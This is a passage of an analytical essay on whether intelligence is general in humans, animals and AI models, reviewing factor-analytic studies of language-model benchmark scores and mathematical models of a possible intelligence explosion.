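Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that its behaviour or inner workings resemble ours, and "strange" to the extent that they don't. Neither term implies a ranking. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and an AI system's is stranger than either, because the system shares none of our evolutionary history or bodily needs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect strange intelligences to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any human would make, sometimes on the same kind of task.

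Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for people to notice could make a program mislabel it. Some critics took such mistakes as proof that the programs had never learned what the objects were. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which people don't take as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

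They conclude that one bizarre failure does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success on one task, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has broad abilities. The first conclusion is sound, but a single failure can still matter a great deal. A driver needs to know whether a car will mistake a lorry for the sky, however well it does on other tasks.

The second conclusion depends on how abilities correlate. If two tests correlate at 0.5, someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one should, on average, score one standard deviation above average on the other. If the tests are unrelated, the first score doesn't help predict the second. Psychologists can draw conclusions about other abilities from a vocabulary test because they have given many people both that test and others. We can't assume the same correlations hold for machines, but we could find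 out by giving many machines many tests. If their scores correlated strongly, one success would be better evidence of other abilities than Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow.

### The dispute over human generality

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that people have broader abilities than chess programs, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They consider two reasons for thinking it is general and call both circular. The first is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, moving around and reasoning about abstractions. The second is that people can learn to specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that anyone who gives these reasons is defining generality by what humans do and then treating humans as the model of it. In their view, evolution made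 us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is chess. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player in history, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that even our ability to adapt has narrow limits. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes LeCun saying on a podcast that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through all the branching sequences of moves.

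The example shows that the best human players are far from the limits of what is possible. It is weaker evidence about generality, which depends on how many things someone can learn, not on how close they come to perfection at each. Carlsen can also read a newspaper and hold a conversation, while most chess programs can only play chess.

In December 2025 Hassabis replied to LeCun on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program, and could therefore learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was impressed that people had invented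 chess in the first place, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are not general in Hassabis's sense either, because human time, memory and attention are finite. Kelly had made the same objection in 2017 to people who expect computers to reproduce human thinking. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, but could not finish many of them in a lifetime. At ten seconds a step, a program with a trillion steps would take more than 300,000 years, while a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish it in about 17 minutes.

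Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but it is also true of any other mind or machine. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸, that take ten yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No person or machine could learn more than a minute fraction of these rules, and almost all of them are as patternless as a series of coin tosses. If generality required learning them all, nothing could be general. It still matters whether people can learn more of the useful rules than other minds can, and even Kelly (2015), a critic of human generality, granted in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* that human intelligence can solve more kinds of problems than any other kind of mind we have met.

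Much of the dispute is therefore about what "general" means. Hassabis uses the word for unusual breadth and the ability to learn, while LeCun reserves it for a mind without large gaps. But at Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as the ability to quickly learn to outperform people at any human task, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. Their emphasis on learning fits a later comment by LeCun, reported in The Decoder, that people show real intelligence when they solve a new problem without prior training.

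They expect specialised systems to get there first. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built it for that one task. Training a single system on many tasks can also make it worse at some of them. They say the AI that predicts protein shapes should not also be the one that does our laundry. But they allow that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each task to the right specialised part, and that system would look general to its users. Their proposed goal also requires at least as much breadth as people have, since the system must be able to learn to beat us at every human task.

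### General factors in animals

If animals have something like a general ability, individuals that do well on one kind of task should tend to do well on many others, but they need not if brains consist of separate tools for separate problems.

The evidence mostly suggests that animals' scores on different cognitive tasks correlate positively. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reviews several experiments in which Matzel and colleagues gave mice five learning tasks. Performance on all five correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variation. Mice that did well also tended to do better on measures of working memory, as is true of people. Locurto and colleagues found contrary evidence in mice. Most bird species tested gave results similar to those for mice and people, but song sparrows produced two factors, and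 some tasks did not load on the first, perhaps because the sparrows' performance was inconsistent from year to year. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), researchers have also reported a general factor in dogs and non-human primates.

A factor that accounts for 40 percent of the variation sounds about as strong as the human one, but the number of tasks makes a difference. If n tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

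(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

A general factor can account for 40 percent of the variance in five tasks if the tasks correlate with each other at only 0.25. With twelve tasks, the correlation must be about 0.35, or about 0.45 to reach the 50 percent that is common on human test batteries. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) describes a general factor as one that loads positively on every task and accounts for more than 30 percent of the variance. Three completely unrelated tasks would pass the 30 percent threshold, because each component would account for a third of the variance.

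The correlations may also have a fairly narrow cause. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of a wild bird, notes that the tasks in a battery may all depend on the same mechanism, such as associative learning. If every task requires an animal to link a signal with food, animals that form such links quickly will do well on all of them. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), a study of dogs, treats the common factor it found as a statistical construct until further evidence connects it with general intelligence. Some researchers have suggested that animals rely more on associative learning in these tests, while people work out rules. If so, mice and people could have general factors of the same size with different causes.

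Even a strong general factor in every species would not let us rank the species. The factor summarises how members of one species differ from one another, not how well the species does as a whole. If we added 50 points to every mouse's score in a maze, mice would be much better at mazes, but the correlations among their scores and their general factor would stay the same. We could also create an IQ scale for mice with an average of 100. A mouse with an IQ of 130 would then be ahead of about 98 percent of mice, but this would not make it as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 130.

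To rank species, we would have to compare them on the same tasks. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009), a study of cotton-top tamarin monkeys, cites a meta-analysis of several groups of primates in which species that did well on some tasks tended to do well on others. Kelly therefore went too far if he meant there is no evidence for any order among animals. But according to the tamarin study, such correlations may be spurious. If some species were calmer around experimenters, for example, they might score higher on everything. And an order among closely related species, on tasks that humans chose, would not tell us how to rank distantly related animals such as octopuses.

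### Comparing minds without a complete ranking

A commentary on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis concludes that it is not really meaningful to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent. Dogs read human gestures and tones of voice better than chimpanzees do, and crows use tools in ways that dogs can't. That conclusion is reasonable for a dog and a crow, since each is better at something, but it doesn't follow that no two minds can be compared.

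The computer scientist Ed Felten made this objection to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball requires several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so they are better centre fielders than he is, however we weight the skills. In the same way, even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can be smarter than another by being better on all of them. Felten's example refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

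One reader replied that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. The problem is real, because no agent dominates another across every computable environment. But Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which doesn't require dominance in every environment. We therefore need only a list of tasks that matter to us, and the machine can do worse than humans on a few of them.

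Suppose a machine beats humans by 20 points on 98 of 100 tasks and loses by 20 points on the other two. The machine does not dominate humans, but humans score higher overall only if those two tasks carry more than half of the total weight. If all tasks are weighted equally, those two carry 2 percent. People could therefore disagree widely about the weights and still agree that the machine was ahead.

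Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs. He compares a mind that does everything to a Swiss army knife, which does nothing as well as a specialised tool. He adds that after 200 years of industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at all the physical tasks that person does. This is a better argument than the claim about meaning, because it gives a reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence. But a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, not every specialised machine. A Swiss army knife is a poor saw, but it cuts wood better than bare hands do. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for specialisation has the same limit, since a machine that was worse than specialised machines at folding proteins and at folding laundry might still beat every human at both.

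Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but they think savant systems are much more likely, because people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as the two work differently. Their argument about weights does not support this prediction, which is about what engineers will manage to build. An aeroplane works differently from a bird and still can't land on a twig, but it flies faster and carries more. How much our remaining advantages matter will depend on what they are. If a machine surpassed people at science, business and military planning, few people would be much reassured by its inability to tidy a kitchen.

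## Whether AI systems have a general factor

Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether abilities are correlated in AI systems as they are in people. They use Spearman's method, with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as arithmetic problems or programming exercises, used to compare AI systems. Most of the systems are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write programs. The researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and analyse the correlations between the columns.

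As in animals, a general factor describes differences between individuals, so a single model can't have one on its own.

It is harder to say what counts as one model than what counts as one person, because anyone can copy a freely available model, adjust it slightly and publish it under a new name. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and kept 591 after removing near-copies, partly by comparing the models' names. They got very similar results when they kept 1,599 or 2,415.

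### Three factors or one

The first of these studies seemed to count against a general factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The scores mostly correlated positively, at 0.56 on average, but the researchers thought three factors explained them better than one. They called these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), and the three together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting words (−0.50), which would be odd if all the scores depended on one ability.

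But the three factors also correlated with one another, as Thurstone's abilities did when he tested schoolchildren. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22. Since 0.43 × 0.51 is 0.22, one general factor could produce all three correlations if it were nearly the same as comprehension. Finding three factors therefore doesn't rule out a general one above them, but these correlations aren't evidence that it exists, because one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The sample was only 29 models, so the true correlation between language modelling and reasoning could plausibly be anything from −0.14 to 0.53. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledged that their three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

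Ilić and Gignac studied far more models and found a strong general factor. Across 591 models, scores on 12 tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance. For people, they give a typical average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor is correspondingly weaker.

The factor looks stronger in machines than in people partly because of the tests. Language models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds or thousands of questions, and chance then has little effect on the scores. Ilić and Gignac put the median reliability of their tests at 0.97, and suggest that parts of a standard human IQ test reach only 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.75 for the models, and from about 0.48 to about 0.61 for people.

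The models' tests were also more alike than those in a human battery. None tested spatial ability, and nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. A fairer comparison is with the verbal parts of human IQ tests, which correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60. If these are no more reliable than the other parts, the same correction raises their correlations to 0.71 to 0.77, about the same as for the models. So longer and more similar tests could account for the whole difference between the models' correlations and people's.

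Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. The statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. The data supported only one narrower factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, which is what the language models have learned from a vast amount of text. They therefore called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence.

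### A test that does not fit

Larger and more recent samples still produce one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those random data would produce. This left one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

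Haznitrama and colleagues saw this as a weakness of the benchmarks, since ten tests of the same thing tell us little more than one. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental abilities in people, and gave them to ten models:

- In Raven's matrices, the model sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out what belongs in the gap.
- In a spatial memory test, it opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and loses marks for pointless searches, such as reopening a box it has just found empty.
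- In a card-sorting test, it has to discover a rule for matching cards from being told whether each match is right. The rule later changes without warning.

Models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. But when the researchers presented Raven's matrices as pictures, the correlation was only 0.09. This is surprising, because Raven's matrices are a standard test of fluid intelligence, which is closely related to g in people. The result is very uncertain, though, because with ten models an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

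There is better evidence that pictures are a separate difficulty for these models. People in a small pilot study solved about 44 percent of the matrices written out as symbols, while people in an earlier study solved 81 percent of the picture version. The models, however, generally did better with text. On the spatial memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to a picture, although it contained no new information.

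Only GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tended to struggle with the same tasks as the human volunteers. For each of the other eight models, task difficulty was either not clearly related to difficulty for people or negatively related to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel had this kind of pattern in mind when they described machine intelligence as strange. The pattern suggests that the general factor found in standard benchmarks may be weaker in a battery with more visual tasks, just as the human factor covers verbal and mathematical tests better than tests of coordination.

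### Models released years apart

If we gave the same mental tests to children aged four to sixteen and ignored their ages, we would find a very large general factor, because older children are better than younger ones at almost everything. Studies of AI models often make a similar comparison by mixing older and newer models, and the newer ones are usually better at most tasks.

Suppose that models released in one year average 30 on each of two benchmarks, and models released two years later average 80 on each. Within each year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5, and scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. If there are equally many old and new models, the variance between the two groups is 25², or 625, and the variance within each group is 5², or 25. Across all the models, the two benchmarks correlate at 625 ÷ (625 + 25), or about 0.96, even though they are uncorrelated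 among models of the same age.

The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among the benchmarks it tracks, but warned that the figure depends heavily on release dates. Its data for one measure cover models from 2019 to 2025, while its data for another cover only models released since December 2024. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on nearly any test. Comparing models released within a few months of each other gives a better idea of whether different abilities vary together.

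Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected the published scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then used each model's release date to predict its scores and analysed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. All the correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance. Progress over time had therefore inflated the factor's apparent strength but did not fully explain it.

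He also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks because too few models had results on all five:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2019 to February 2023** | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| **March 2023 to March 2024** | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| **April to September 2024** | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| **From September 2024** | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

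Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In his account, developers at first all built larger models and trained them on more text, so their models improved at everything together. They later began to specialise, and some built reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. These models did especially well at hard mathematics and science.

The last figure in the table comes from only four models, too few to support this story. When Krakauer checked for chance results by shuffling the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which removes any real relationship between them, the first component still accounted for at least 64 percent of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure even more often. The data from this period therefore can't show whether the general factor had weakened, strengthened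 or disappeared.

The earlier drop from 92 to 80 percent compares a figure from eight models with one from seven. Krakauer regards a similar fall on the five-benchmark battery, from 92 to 77 percent, as real evidence that developers were specialising. But correlations based on so few models are very imprecise. Correlations also fall as benchmarks become too easy, even if the same general ability still lies behind the scores. When most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance. Thurstone's university students produced low correlations for a similar reason.

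Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative once he removed the general factor. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another. However, removing the factor would produce mostly negative correlations even without trade-offs. The remainder is how much better or worse a model did on each benchmark than its general level would suggest. When all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general level, as they do here, these differences must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own level on one benchmark has to be below it on another. With five benchmarks of equal variance, the average correlation has to be −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

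After he removed the general factor, competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming. These exceptions suggest that smaller groups of related skills may exist beneath it, as they do in people.

### Model size

Models also differ in how many parameters they have, which are the values adjusted during training. A larger model can capture more complicated patterns, which could help with almost any task. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its score on the general factor. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters, and scores improved more slowly above that.

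Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the general factor is illusory and mainly a proxy for model size. He used 4,395 models and 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and naming the shape that a piece of code would draw. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which made up 72 percent of the explained variance. Size accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns included size in the analysis and adjusted the scores for guessing and for the limits at the top and bottom of the scale, he found three substantial factors instead of one dominant one, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 percent.

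Kearns's results don't support such a strong conclusion. He also ran a version with the adjusted scores but without size, and the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent. So adjusting the scores broke up the factor, and including size made hardly any difference. His factors could also correlate with one another, so a general factor could again account for them at a higher level.

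In a simpler and more useful calculation in the same thesis, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. The average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between abilities, but what remains is about as strong as the average correlation between human mental tests.

Even if size explained the whole general factor in AI systems, one could still argue that the factor has a single cause. Brain size is a traditional candidate for what lies behind g, so a general factor that depends on network size might seem to support the single-cause claim. Kearns would answer that size is a feature of a model's design, not an ability. Both points are reasonable, because size could be a single cause of the correlations and still work by improving many separate skills. A larger budget can likewise improve a hospital's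 surgery and its cooking without improving any skill that surgeons and cooks share.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses the correlations to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed it to compare models over periods so long that the older benchmarks become too easy to distinguish the newer models. The index gives each model one number for general capability, and each benchmark has an S-shaped curve showing the score to expect from a model at any point on the scale. A common formula for such a curve is

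expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Suppose that one benchmark has a difficulty of 130, another has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73 percent on the easier benchmark and 27 percent on the harder one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88 and 50 percent.

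In practice we know only the scores, so a computer searches for the other numbers, choosing values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. We can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models that took both tests. The scale is arbitrary, so adding ten to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would not change the predicted scores.

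Because every curve rises, the index implies that the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark, apart from chance. This is a much stronger claim than that abilities correlate, and it doesn't always hold for real models.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of Raven's matrices. When the models had to choose from eight possible answers, xAI's Grok 4 Fast solved 69 percent of the puzzles and GPT-5 solved 54 percent. When they had to write out the answers to the same puzzles, Grok 4 Fast fell to 55.5 percent and GPT-5 rose to 60.5 percent. The researchers had switched off Grok 4 Fast's step-by-step reasoning for this test, which may have helped it with the multiple-choice version. No single number for each model can predict this reversal, which came from changing only the form of the answer.

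Such reversals would matter less if they were rare or random. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a pattern in the variation that the main dimension doesn't explain. In the data behind the index, the first component accounted for about half of the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. That is much less than Krakauer's 90 percent and close to the usual figure for people, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. They include playing games, operating a computer and understanding video as well as answering questions.

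The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks on a computer, and low if they were good at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore called the component "Claudiness". Judged on the statistics alone, the component could easily be a fluke, but it matches what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities. The company had concentrated on models that could write software with little supervision, and those models had not been exceptional at advanced mathematics.

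### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main dimension. In what it calls the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model's performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

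On the contingent explanation, scores on different tests correlate because developers who spend heavily on one test also spend heavily on the others. Similarly, a rich country that wins many Olympic medals in swimming will often win many in cycling too, because it can pay for pools, tracks and coaches. This doesn't show that its swimmers can cycle. Thomson's and Turkheimer's alternatives to g depended on different tests drawing on some of the same abilities, but the contingent explanation doesn't require the tests to have any abilities in common.

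Shared training material could have a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that cover history, medicine, law and computer code. A model that has learned more from this text will do better on questions about all of these subjects, even if learning history doesn't help with medicine. Some models' training data may also include the benchmark questions and answers, which would raise those models' scores without improving any ability except recall.

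More factor analyses of the same kind of data won't settle which explanation is right, because both predict that scores will correlate. A better test would be to take several copies of one model, give each the same amount of extra training in a different skill, and then test every copy on all the skills. If there is one underlying ability, training in mathematics should also improve programming, translation and medical diagnosis, whereas if the skills are separate, each copy should improve mainly at the skill it practised. The copies would all have the same size, age and original training, so none of these could explain the result. Psychologists can hardly run this experiment on people, because they can't repeat someone's upbringing with one change.

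Researchers could test how much shared text matters by training models of equal size from scratch on different mixtures of text. If models trained on more legal text were better at law but not at chemistry, this would suggest that models usually do well at both because their training text covers both.

Another possible test is to find a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has tried to improve, and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Epoch AI suggested this but saw two obstacles. First, outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Second, benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, and a collection of such benchmarks would make abilities look less connected than they are.

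The evidence so far is mixed. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were better at reasoning but worse at predicting words, and Anthropic's models are strong at programming without being equally strong at mathematics. Both results fit the contingent world better. But Epoch AI notes that early language models, trained only to predict ordinary internet text, overtook specialised programs at many language tasks they hadn't been trained for, so skill can evidently spread far beyond what a model has practised. The two worlds are extremes, and a model could have some abilities that improve together and others that need separate work.

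### General ability as a level

Most computer scientists use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a machine that reaches roughly human level. Ilić and Gignac prefer a definition that Gignac and Eva Szodorai had proposed, in which the phrase refers to the positive correlations between abilities. AI systems can meet one definition without meeting the other. A hundred weak models could have a strong general factor if those that did better at one task usually did better at the others. A single machine that matched people at everything would be generally intelligent in the usual sense, but a correlation can't be calculated from one machine.

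Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a typical definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025. According to Krakauer, they define it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and base their measurements on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. Measuring the broad abilities separately makes it harder for an outstanding result in one area to hide a serious weakness in another. On the spatial memory test, for example, GPT-5 was nearly perfect when given a written description of the boxes but much less reliable with a picture alone, and an average of the two results would hide this weakness.

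However, psychologists developed the hierarchy by studying how people differ, and machines may not differ in the same ways. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into four of its broad abilities and failed. Their tests may have been too similar to separate the four, and models' abilities may also divide in other ways, such as between text and pictures. The hierarchy can still serve as a checklist of what an educated adult can do, because the items on a checklist don't have to be separate factors in machines. But if we add the items up into one score, we again have to decide how much each should count. We could avoid that choice by requiring the adult level on every item, but then we couldn't tell which of two machines that fall short is closer.

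## Whether an intelligence explosion requires a single quantity

If there is no correct way to add up a machine's abilities, it is unclear what would grow in an "intelligence explosion", the rapid rise in machine intelligence that some people expect once machines can improve themselves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on a single scale. The original argument for an explosion does not rely on such a ranking, but a later mathematical version seems to.

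The British statistician Irving John Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His definition doesn't need a total score, because it compares the machine with people one activity at a time. It also guarantees that the machine is good at designing machines.

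Good did not say how much better each new machine would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of design skill and builds a second that scores 110. If every machine improves on the last by 10 percent, the next scores are 121 and 133, and the gains keep growing. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the next scores are 115 and 117.5, and no machine ever reaches 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject for this reason Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. New ideas may become harder to find, or a shortage of something else may hold back progress.

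### Bostrom's growth equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the process with an equation for the rate of growth. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives it as

dI/dt = O ÷ R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it is increasing. O is the effort put into improving the system, which Bostrom calls optimization power, and R is how hard the system is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance. Human researchers supply all the effort at first. Once the system can work on itself, it adds its own effort, and a more intelligent system adds more. Benthall therefore writes O as αI + β, where αI is the system's contribution and β is the researchers'.

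Suppose that R stays constant, and leave out the researchers, whose share of the effort shrinks as the system improves. Then

dI/dt = (α/R) × I

so intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its present level. The solution is

I(t) = I₀ × e^((α/R)t)

where I₀ is the level at the start. This is exponential growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of an animal population in which births outnumber deaths by a fixed percentage. If α/R is 0.1 a year, intelligence doubles about every seven years. If it is 1, intelligence doubles about every eight months.

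The result changes if improvement gets harder as intelligence rises. If O is 2I and R is I, then dI/dt is always 2, so intelligence grows at a constant rate. Benthall thought rising difficulty was plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first. He also examined one part of intelligence, the ability to predict. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. After that, it needs better data from the outside world. Benthall concluded that a system could not cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own program. The limits he describes are real, but they would stop an explosion early only if the system started close to them.

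### The dilemma

Bostrom's equation treats intelligence as one variable. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this leaves him with a dilemma. The argument is part of a wider complaint that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses.

If intelligence means the whole range of human cognitive abilities, a superintelligent machine will be good at building AI, because that is one of them. But these abilities may be distinct, and the machine would then have to improve each one separately and keep them in the right balance. In that case, an equation for the growth of intelligence could not use a single variable. If intelligence is instead one abstract quantity, like the one IQ tests are supposed to measure, it can meaningfully be said to grow exponentially. But this quantity need not include skill at building AI. We can easily imagine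 a machine that does brilliantly on IQ tests and is useless at designing other machines.

Bostrom could avoid the problem with an abstract quantity by letting I stand for skill at AI research. The equation would then need no theory of general intelligence. However, it would predict only a machine extraordinarily good at AI research, and Bostrom would still have to explain how that machine became good at persuasion or military strategy. It might design another machine with those skills, but that could require data or experience that skill at AI research doesn't supply.

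The existence of many abilities is a less serious problem, because an equation can have several variables. One early commenter on the essay called the single quantity "a red herring" and pointed out that an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

### Two abilities that help each other

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that AI research requires two abilities, programming (x) and choosing which experiments to run (y). Suppose also that each ability grows at a yearly rate equal to half the level of the other:

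dx/dt = y/2 and dy/dt = x/2

If programming and the choice of experiments both start at 1, they stay equal, so each grows exponentially, at a yearly rate of half its own level. If the system cannot improve its choice of experiments, y stays at 1 and programming grows by only half a point a year.

| Years | Programming, if both abilities can improve | Programming, if choosing experiments cannot improve |
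|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2.7 | 2 |
| **4** | 7.4 | 3 |
| **10** | 148 | 6 |

The two abilities don't have to start at the same level. If programming starts at 2 and choosing experiments at 0, they will be at about 7.5 and 7.3 after four years. How strongly each helps the other matters much more. If y helps x at a rate of a and x helps y at a rate of b, both eventually grow at a rate of √(ab). With a and b both at 0.5, the growth rate is 50 percent a year. If b is only 0.005, the growth rate falls to 5 percent a year, even though a hasn't changed.

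An explosion of this kind therefore doesn't require a single quantity. It requires that abilities improve one another, as in the mutualism model of child development, and that no essential ability stays fixed. Correlated scores don't guarantee either condition. Suppose a hundred machines differ in skill, but each is exactly as good at programming as at choosing experiments, because richer developers spent more on both. The two scores then correlate perfectly. But if nothing a machine does can improve its choice of experiments, its programming will still improve only at a constant rate.

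*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that correlations between abilities are enough to make the idea of an intelligence explosion coherent. It compares intelligence to strength, which is a useful concept because people with strong arms usually have strong legs. Suppose steroids are locked in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can become stronger still. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at designing chips could help to build larger AI systems. The post does not claim that an explosion will happen.

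The steroids would give one boost, but an explosion would need a series of boxes, with each dose making it possible to open the next. Correlations between abilities do matter, though, if they arise because larger networks with more training data get better at almost everything, as the post suggests. One improvement would then raise all the abilities needed for AI research together, so none would be likely to lag behind. A system could still run short of external resources, such as chips or experimental results.

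### Chollet's objection

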